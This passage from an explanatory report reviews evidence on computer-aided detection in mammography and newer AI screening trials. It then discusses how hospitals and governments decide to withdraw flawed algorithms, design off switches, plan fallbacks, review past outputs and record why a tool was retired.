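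The 2007 study came from Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis. Yee calls him one of CAD's most prominent skeptics in *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study*. Fenton and his colleagues examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 clinics in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the clinics began using CAD during that time, so the researchers could compare those clinics' results before and after. Lehman's study instead compared mammograms that radiologists read with and without CAD.

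| | Fenton: before CAD | Fenton: after CAD | Lehman: without CAD | Lehman: with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Callbacks per 1,000 mammograms | 101 | 132 | 91 | 87 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

After the seven clinics in Fenton's study adopted CAD, radiologists called back 31 more women per 1,000, and doctors did about 20% more biopsies. The number of cancers found rose by 0.05 per 1,000, which could easily be chance. Even if that rise was real, there were about 620 extra callbacks for each extra cancer found.

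The study could not settle the most important question, whether CAD helped radiologists find more cancers. Only 156 women with cancer had mammograms at the seven clinics after CAD was introduced, so the sensitivity of 84.0% could plausibly have been as low as 77% or as high as 89%. CAD might have improved detection noticeably without the study being able to confirm it. In *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*, Fenton acknowledged that the study covered few clinics and the first years of CAD, when radiologists might still have been learning to use it. According to Yee, Fenton's 2011 study again found more callbacks with CAD.

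Lehman's study addressed much of this criticism. It included 495,818 mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, all of them digital, whereas much of the earlier research used film. Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the findings. Neither did dividing the women by age or breast density, except in a few small comparisons with conflicting results.

Diagnoses of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early growth confined to the milk ducts, were more common with CAD, at 1.2 per 1,000 mammograms compared with 0.9 without it. It is uncertain whether this is a benefit, because some of these growths would never have become dangerous. The rate of invasive cancer diagnoses was about the same with and without CAD.

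The most worrying result came from 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their odds of detecting a cancer were 47% lower with CAD. For a radiologist who finds 87% of cancers unaided, that would mean a drop to about 78%. But the confidence interval for that estimate runs from about 67% to 87%, so the harm could be large or almost nothing. These radiologists typically used CAD for more than 90% of mammograms, and the few they read without it may have been unusual in some way the researchers couldn't adjust for.

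Pillar quotes Fenton's own suggestion that CAD may once have had a small benefit that was then swamped by the improvement from film to digital images. That would have been a reason to use CAD in the 1990s, but it doesn't justify still paying for it in 2015, at a cost that Lehman and colleagues put at more than $400 million a year.

#### Payment and what happened next

Medicare's payment for CAD gave clinics a reason to use it whether or not it worked. Suppose a clinic reads 10,000 screening mammograms a year and gets an extra $10 for each one it reads with CAD. Switching the software off would cost the clinic $100,000 a year, while any benefit from fewer callbacks would go mostly to patients and insurers.

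The rise in CAD use from under 5% to 74% in seven years fits this explanation, but clinics were also replacing film with digital equipment, which made CAD easier to add. Some radiologists may also have feared a lawsuit if they missed a cancer that the software would have marked. Nobody can cleanly separate these causes without comparison clinics that went digital but received no extra payment. Britain had no such fee and did not adopt CAD for routine screening, but it also had two people read each mammogram.

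In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* (2015), Fenton urged Congress to end Medicare payments for computer-aided detection (CAD). He also wanted society to hold off on broad investment in new medical technologies until large studies had shown that they work in practice and justify their cost. Clinics kept using CAD despite the research. In *Utilization of Computer-Aided Detection for Digital Screening Mammography in the United States* (2018), Keen, Keen and Keen found that about 92% of digital mammography facilities had it in 2016, about the same share as in 2008.

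In 2017, Medicare stopped paying a separate fee for computer-aided detection (CAD) and included it in the billing codes for mammography. Clinics no longer earned more by using CAD, but those that already owned the software still had little reason to switch it off. Bills were now the same whether or not a clinic used CAD, which made it harder to find out whether clinics were abandoning it.

#### Newer AI for mammograms

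The results for CAD don't settle whether current AI for mammography works. CAD's programmers largely specified what a suspicious area looks like, such as a cluster of bright specks. Current systems learn from very large numbers of mammograms with known outcomes and can give the whole examination a risk score. A clinic can use that score to decide how many people should read the images, a decision CAD's marks were poorly suited to guide.

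The evidence is also better. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to ordinary screening, with two radiologists reading each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram. Usually, two radiologists read only those with the highest scores, and one read the rest. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.0 per 1,000 screened without it. False alarms were about equally common, and the AI group needed 44% fewer readings.

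Finding more cancers doesn't by itself show that AI improves screening, since some might never have caused harm. So the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screenings, which include those the radiologists missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet* that there were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse by this measure.

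Unlike CAD's early buyers, these researchers studied real patients, made a fair comparison and followed up the women whom screening had cleared. But they tested only one product, in a program with two readers. An American clinic with a single reader would use AI differently, so it can't assume the same benefit.

### When keeping a flawed tool is reasonable

A flawed tool can still be better than what would replace it. *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) compared one reader using CAD with two human readers in a British trial of about 31,000 women. The single reader with CAD detected 87.2% of the cancers and the pair detected 87.7%, though the single reader called back slightly more women. So the older CAD software, which seemed to add nothing for an American radiologist working alone, could perhaps stand in for a second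 reader in Britain where one was hard to find.

Removing a flawed tool can also create work. Staff may have forgotten the old procedure, and a hospital that drops a tool just before an upgrade disrupts everyone's work twice. Suppose an alert wastes 2.5 hours of staff time a day and the vendor promises a much better version in three months. Waiting would waste about 225 hours, while removing the alert now and installing the new version later would take 400 more hours than upgrading directly. The hospital should therefore wait, assuming patients do equally well either way.

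Now suppose the vendor postpones the new version by three months, and does so again every time the date approaches. The same calculation favors waiting each time. After a year, the hospital has wasted about 900 hours to avoid the 400 that removal would have taken. Every decision looked sensible, but only because the hospital kept believing the vendor's date. Removal takes fewer hours than waiting if the wait will exceed 160 days, so after one or two postponements the hospital should stop using the vendor's estimate and make its own.

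The reasons for keeping a tool may sound the same whether or not anyone has thought about them. The difference lies in the evidence behind them:

| Reason for keeping the tool | Evidence that supports it | Sign of inertia |
|---|---|---|
| Removal is too costly | An estimate of future costs, including staff time with and without the tool | The estimate includes money already spent |
| The alternative is worse | Recent results for both on similar cases | Staff only remember that the old way was bad |
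| An improved version is coming | A date, test results and a limit on how long to wait | The date has moved several times and nobody has changed the plan |

The evidence also has to be recent and cover the cases the tool didn't flag. It helps if someone who didn't choose the tool looks at the comparison.

Organizations may find it useful to ask whether they would adopt the tool today if they didn't already have it. If not, it may still be worth keeping, but only if removing it would do more harm than its disadvantages do. An American clinic using CAD in 2016 would have had trouble arguing that this was true for its patients, and its strongest reason for keeping the software was the fee. Radiologists could read mammograms without CAD, the largest study found that they did at least as well that way, and switching it off took little work.

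## How organizations withdraw a tool

Some organizations eventually abandon a flawed tool. *Abandonment* means deciding to stop using a technology after adopting it. The published cases come partly from public fights over algorithms and partly from hospital executives' brief accounts of products they dropped, and the reasons look quite different in the two groups of cases.

### Forty campaigns against algorithms

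Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, examined 40 algorithms that critics wanted withdrawn, in areas such as policing, welfare, hiring and health care. They found the cases through three databases of AI incidents, earlier research, web searches and conversations with experts, then built a timeline for each from news stories, court documents and other public sources. Organizations had abandoned 24 of the 40 in at least one place.

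Their definition of abandonment is narrower than the usual one, because it covers only decisions to stop developing or using an algorithm on account of its actual or potential harms. The decision comes "from above," from an owner, buyer or government body, but usually after pressure "from below," from the people the algorithm affects and their supporters. Six kinds of event recur in the timelines, though some cases skip a few or go back and forth:

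1. Discovery: people learn that the algorithm exists or that it may do harm.
2. Diagnosis: critics test its output or request records about its design.
3. Dissemination: they take their concerns to the press, social media or the street.
4. Dialogue: the owner responds, sometimes by denying the problem.
5. Decision: the owner, a court or a legislature chooses to repair, keep or abandon it.
6. Death: the organization stops using it and may or may not deal with past harm.

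Withdrawing a tool can take days or years. In May 2023, an activist posted screenshots of Tessa, a chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association, giving advice that might trigger an eating disorder. An executive accused her of lying, but two days after the post, the association announced it would shut Tessa down. In Pittsburgh, a pilot of predictive policing, which uses software to direct police to likely crime spots, ran for 20 months before the public learned of it. Another 20 months passed before the city said the pilot had ended.

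Johnson and colleagues think part of the difference comes from who deals with the algorithm. Anyone could try Tessa and see its answers, while people in Pittsburgh couldn't object to software they hadn't heard of. A chatbot is also easy to remove because little else depends on it. Court cases were the slowest route. After an algorithm in Idaho cut people's home care, their lawyers spent about 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice before they won a settlement.

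Press coverage preceded many of the decisions, but this may partly reflect the choice of cases. The researchers needed enough public material to build a timeline, so they would have missed most algorithms that organizations dropped quietly. Few owners explained their decisions publicly, and Johnson and colleagues suspect that money sometimes mattered more than the sources show. The figure of 24 out of 40 can't be read as an abandonment rate, because nobody knows how many other algorithms drew complaints.

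#### Repair or abandonment

Many owners tried to repair an algorithm before giving it up, keeping the automation running while they worked to improve it. Epic, for example, rebuilt its sepsis model. Jordan's government stopped using an algorithm to set cash aid amounts after people complained that the amounts were arbitrary, but it kept using the algorithm to decide who was eligible. The program was still running when the study came out.

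Repairing a system makes sense when it does a worthwhile job badly, but it doesn't help when people object to the job itself. More accurate facial recognition, for instance, would misidentify fewer people in a crowd, but someone who opposes police surveillance would probably object to it even more.

### What hospitals say about the tools they dropped

Hospital tools seldom attract campaigns like these, partly because patients don't know about them. Most of what is public comes from executives talking to the trade press, as in Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25*. UW Health has published a more systematic account, Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022), in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, which covers ten deployments and two retirements across nine applications. With Nebraska Medicine's canceled pilot,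 the main cases are:

| Health system | What it dropped | Stated reason | Type of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baptist Health South Florida | Virtual guide to the right level of care | Fewer than 100 users a month; advice usually too urgent | Disuse and inaccuracy |
| Nebraska Medicine | Cancer registry pilot | Accuracy stuck near 80% | Inaccuracy |
| FMOL Health, Louisiana | Billing tool, before launch | Far more complex to set up than promised | Cost and effort |
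| City of Hope, California | Commercial tool for improving clinical documentation | Worries about data security and privacy | Risk of harm |
| Mahaska Health, Iowa | Separate AI pilots | Unproven in clinical work, or likely to duplicate Epic's plans | Weak evidence; replacement by the record vendor |
| UW Health | Model predicting crowded days in an emergency department | Permanent staffing had increased | No longer needed |

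UW Health had used its crowding model to decide when to call in an extra doctor. As patient numbers grew, the hospital raised its daily staffing, so it no longer needed the extra shift or the model. The model still worked, so retiring it depended on someone noticing that it was no longer useful.

Hospitals may be increasingly replacing AI tools with versions from their record vendor. Bruce (2026), in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, reports that technology leaders are dropping tools that patients ignored or that the record vendor Epic made redundant, and mentions fall-detection cameras at Renown Health in Nevada. In HFMA's *Why hospitals and health systems are trimming vendors from their AI roster* (2026), Kevin Coloton, who runs a billing services company, describes hospitals that favor Epic's version if it is nearly as good, even if Epic has only planned it. He also attributes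 the cuts to poor financial returns. A vendor's promise of future features is a weak reason to drop a tool that works now or to keep one that doesn't.

### Are tools dropped for being unused or for being wrong?

It would be useful to know whether hospitals mostly drop tools that nobody uses or tools that give wrong answers. If disuse is the main reason, a popular but inaccurate tool could stay in use for a long time.

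The cases in the table don't settle this. Two involve wrong output, and one of those also involves low use. The rest involve effort, privacy, duplication or a change in the hospital's needs. Neither wrong output nor low use always leads to withdrawal. John Muir Health in California kept several pilots despite poor adoption and disappointing results because the vendors were still improving the tools, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

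These executives are also a selected sample. Reporters interview people who are willing to talk, and those people choose which failure to describe. Describing a vendor that oversold its product is much safer than describing an injured patient, so harm is probably underrepresented. The more careful sources can't correct for this, because they select cases differently. Johnson and colleagues included only cases about harm, while Liao and colleagues use "retirement" only for tools that are no longer needed and exclude removals for errors or poor performance. Differences between their findings would therefore reflect their definitions more than what hospitals do.

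Organizations probably still withdraw more tools for disuse than for errors, because disuse is easier to see. Suppose a group of hospitals has 40 tools that hardly anyone uses and another 40 that are often wrong. The hospitals find 36 of the unused tools from login records, but they check accuracy so rarely that they identify only 10 of the inaccurate ones. If they drop every tool with a known problem, they will drop 36 for disuse and 10 for errors, although the two problems are equally common.

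The two reasons can also be hard to separate. In 90% of cases, Baptist's guide recommended urgent or emergency care when a more suitable option was available. Patients may have stayed away because the advice was bad, or they may never have found the tool. Low use meant that at most about 90 patients a month got the wrong advice. With 5,000 users and the same error rate, 4,500 patients would have got the wrong advice even though the usage figures looked excellent.

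#### Useful tools that clinicians decline or drop

Clinicians sometimes reject tools that work well. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2025), in *Sociotechnical influences on the adoption and use of AI-enabled clinical decision support*, interviewed 22 eye care professionals in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Most were open to AI that helps with clinical decisions, but only four used it, two of them regularly. Another four weren't sure whether a tool they regularly used contained AI. The interviewees' requirements covered all seven domains of the NASSS framework, so a more accurate model would have met only some of them. People who volunteer for an interview about AI may be more interested in it than their colleagues.

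Schaffernak and colleagues point out that slow connections and bad light in the Thai eye clinics led some nurses to give up on the screening system, although it later caught more sight-threatening disease than the specialists did. A manager who looked only at how often nurses used it might have withdrawn a tool that could save people's sight.

Before withdrawing a tool because few people use it, a deployer should check how accurate it is for those who still do, and ask the others why they stopped. If the output is good and the obstacle is, for example, a dark room, adding a lamp may be enough. If the output is bad, it is better that few people use the tool.

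### Deciding to switch off

Suppose the vendor's repair to the note-writing tool from the earlier example doesn't work. Reviewers still find a husband's drugs on his wife's medication list, and the health system has to take the tool away from the 40 clinicians at the first clinic.

#### The trigger

Joyce and colleagues recommend setting safety thresholds before launch, each with a plan for pausing or disabling the tool. Setting a lower threshold for a pause than for permanent withdrawal helps, because a pause is easy to reverse. One wrong drug reaching a patient could justify switching off the note-writing tool the same day, but ending the contract should require more evidence, such as the failed repair.

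Tools whose performance declines gradually need a scheduled review, since no single event will prompt one. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) describes a July meeting of about 50 health system executives, faculty and sponsors in Los Angeles. Health systems could explain in detail how they approve a tool, but were vague about who checks it 18 months later. If a tool has no owner or review date, it may not be reviewed until someone is injured.

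#### Authority

Someone must have the authority to act on the trigger. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) advises giving oversight groups real authority to say no and having them meet often enough to keep up with AI. Joyce and colleagues add that the people who oversee a tool should, if possible, be different from the team that deployed it. This is sensible because the deployment team would otherwise have to announce the failure of its own project.

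For emergencies, a hospital could let the senior nurse or doctor on each shift suspend a tool on their own ward, and let one on-call manager suspend it everywhere. Staff will hesitate to use this power if they think they will have to defend every false alarm, so the hospital should say in advance that it would rather have some unnecessary pauses than miss a real failure.

#### The off switch

Hospitals have begun to design the off switch before a tool goes live, according to Parkview Health's Hasan Ahmad and others interviewed by Bruce (2026) in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*. UCHealth in Colorado uses AI agents for administrative work that have an immediate kill switch and full audit logs and cannot place medical orders, according to the blog Awesome Capital (2026). There seems to be no published test of how well such switches work in an emergency.

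An organization that designs its off switch early can make it selective. Parkview launched 18 generative features at once. Stopping one bad feature with a single switch would also turn off 17 working ones, so staff would be reluctant to use it. Separate switches for each feature and department make a pause less disruptive, though someone then has to know which switch to use.

The designers also have to decide what switching the tool off will do. For a sepsis alert, the hospital can hide the output and keep the model running in the background, which returns it to a silent trial and helps the hospital find the fault. An agent that books appointments would keep acting if the hospital only hid its output, so its switch has to stop new actions and cancel those still in the queue, and staff need a log of what it has already done. UCHealth keeps agents away from medical orders, which leaves less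 to undo when an agent is switched off.

A hospital may be unable to turn off AI that is built into a larger product. Jennifer McCaney of UCLA Health told the Los Angeles meeting that nearly every product a health system buys will soon have a part built on an AI model, which the vendor will update on its own schedule. UW Health's committee acknowledges that it may not know about AI inside products that vendors don't market as algorithms. Before signing a contract, a hospital should ask whether it can turn off an AI feature without losing the rest of the product.

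### Doing the work without the tool

The tool's work still has to get done after someone switches it off. Joyce and colleagues recommend preparing a substitute procedure in advance so that care isn't disrupted. In the example, the tool saves each clinician about 20 minutes a day, so without it the clinic has to find around 13 extra hours of clinicians' time daily. It could shorten its appointment list for two weeks or bring in temporary scribes. If it does neither, clinicians will probably write the notes at home.

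Some organizations have had to invent a substitute under pressure. Arkansas used an algorithm to set how many hours of home care disabled people received. When a court ruled against the algorithm, officials scrambled to create a new process and train people to do the assessments. Johnson and colleagues advise an algorithm's owners to limit how many other processes depend on it and to budget for a backup. The backup costs money every year and may never be needed, so it is an obvious target for cuts.

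A written procedure also works only if staff can follow it. The Brooklyn Hospital Center in New York requires staff to be able to do a task themselves before they use AI for it, according to DistilINFO's *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule*. This rule addresses new staff who might otherwise never learn the task, but it doesn't prevent skills from fading later, as may have happened to the Polish colonoscopy doctors. A hospital would therefore also need regular practice without the tool.

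The eating disorders association had dismissed its helpline staff after they decided to unionize, and intended to direct people to Tessa instead. When it shut Tessa down about a week after the news broke, it had no helpline staff to fall back on. An organization that plans to cut staff because of an AI system should probably wait until the system has been through at least one serious failure, or keep enough people to cover for it.

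### Telling the users

Users need to know when the tool will stop, why, what to do instead and whether to check anything they have already done with it. A clinician who is told only that "the note-writing tool is unavailable" may assume that the server is down and wait. If the message explains that the tool has been putting relatives' drugs on patients' medication lists, the clinician may remember a visit last week and look at the note again.

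Users may also find their own replacement if the organization doesn't offer a decent one. At the Los Angeles meeting, a moderator asked who would be tempted to use a favorite personal AI tool at work if they could get away with it, and almost everyone raised a hand, though they were largely the people responsible for the rules. Nasim Eftekhari of City of Hope said that telling staff to stop using an outside tool works only when the approved one is at least as good. Withdrawing the note-writing tool could make things worse if ten of the 40 clinicians start pasting patients' details into a chatbot that nobody at the hospital has tested.

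The deployer should also tell the vendor and the product's other users. Johnson and colleagues found that other organizations often keep using an algorithm after one drops it. The predictive policing company PredPol still had contracts with dozens of American cities after others had ended theirs, and it changed its name to Geolitica a month after Los Angeles police stopped using its software.

### Going back over past cases

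Switching a tool off prevents new errors but doesn't correct old ones. In most of the cases where organizations abandoned an algorithm already in use, Johnson and colleagues found no sign that anyone reconsidered its past decisions. As far as they could tell, Oregon didn't reopen child welfare investigations it had closed while using a screening algorithm, and employers didn't look again at rejected résumés.

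Only a few organizations reversed a tool's past decisions or compensated the people affected. British exam boards withdrew all the school grades that an algorithm had assigned in 2020 and used teachers' assessments instead. The Dutch government paid €30,000 to each family it had falsely accused of benefits fraud because of an algorithm. Arkansas had to pay $460,000 to three people whose home care it had cut, while hundreds of others in the same position got nothing.

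In the note-writing example, the first clinic's 24,000 notes probably contain about 120 serious errors. A wrong blood thinner could stay on a patient's medication list and mislead a surgeon years after the clinic withdraws the tool. No clinic will spend the 4,000 hours needed to check every note at ten minutes each.

But the health system knows something about where the errors are. In its sample of 600 notes, visits with a third person made up 60 of the notes and produced two of the three serious errors. If this holds for the rest, the 2,400 notes from such visits contain about 80 of the 120 errors, and reviewers could check them in 400 hours:

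| Notes | Number | Likely serious errors | Hours to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third person present | 2,400 | 80 | 400 |
| No third person | 21,600 | 40 | 3,600 |

Three errors are too few to make these estimates reliable, so reviewers should also check a random sample of the other notes. Software could help by listing drugs that appear in a note but not in the patient's pharmacy records. When reviewers find an error, they need to correct the record, find out whether anyone acted on the error, and tell the patient.

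How urgently an organization needs to review a withdrawn tool's past outputs depends on the tool. Discovering that a tool missed a case of sepsis last month can't help that patient now, although the family may deserve an explanation. A missed eye disease may still be treatable, so a hospital that withdraws a screening tool should start with the patients the tool cleared. An organization may be reluctant to look for errors, because each one it finds could support a legal claim. It would be better to commit to the review before launch, when nobody knows how many errors there will be, and to keep the tool's original outputs so that the review is possible.

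### Recording what happened

The last step is to record why the organization withdrew the tool. UW Health uses separate terms for tools that are no longer needed, performed badly, were replaced by a better version, or never went live. If the record lists all four as "discontinued," the next committee can't tell whether to be suspicious of a vendor's new product.

The record should also include the failure modes, how the hospital discovered them, how long it took to switch the tool off and whether the substitute procedure worked. Some lessons will concern purchasing. Boston Children's Hospital signed up specialized AI vendors early on without fully testing whether its larger platforms could do the same job, and now makes that comparison before any big contract, as its chief innovation officer explains in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI regrets?*

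For every tool they withdraw, hospitals could usefully record how many people were using it at the end and how often it was wrong. If they shared these figures, researchers could find out whether disuse or error leads to more withdrawals, without relying on whichever executives agree to an interview.
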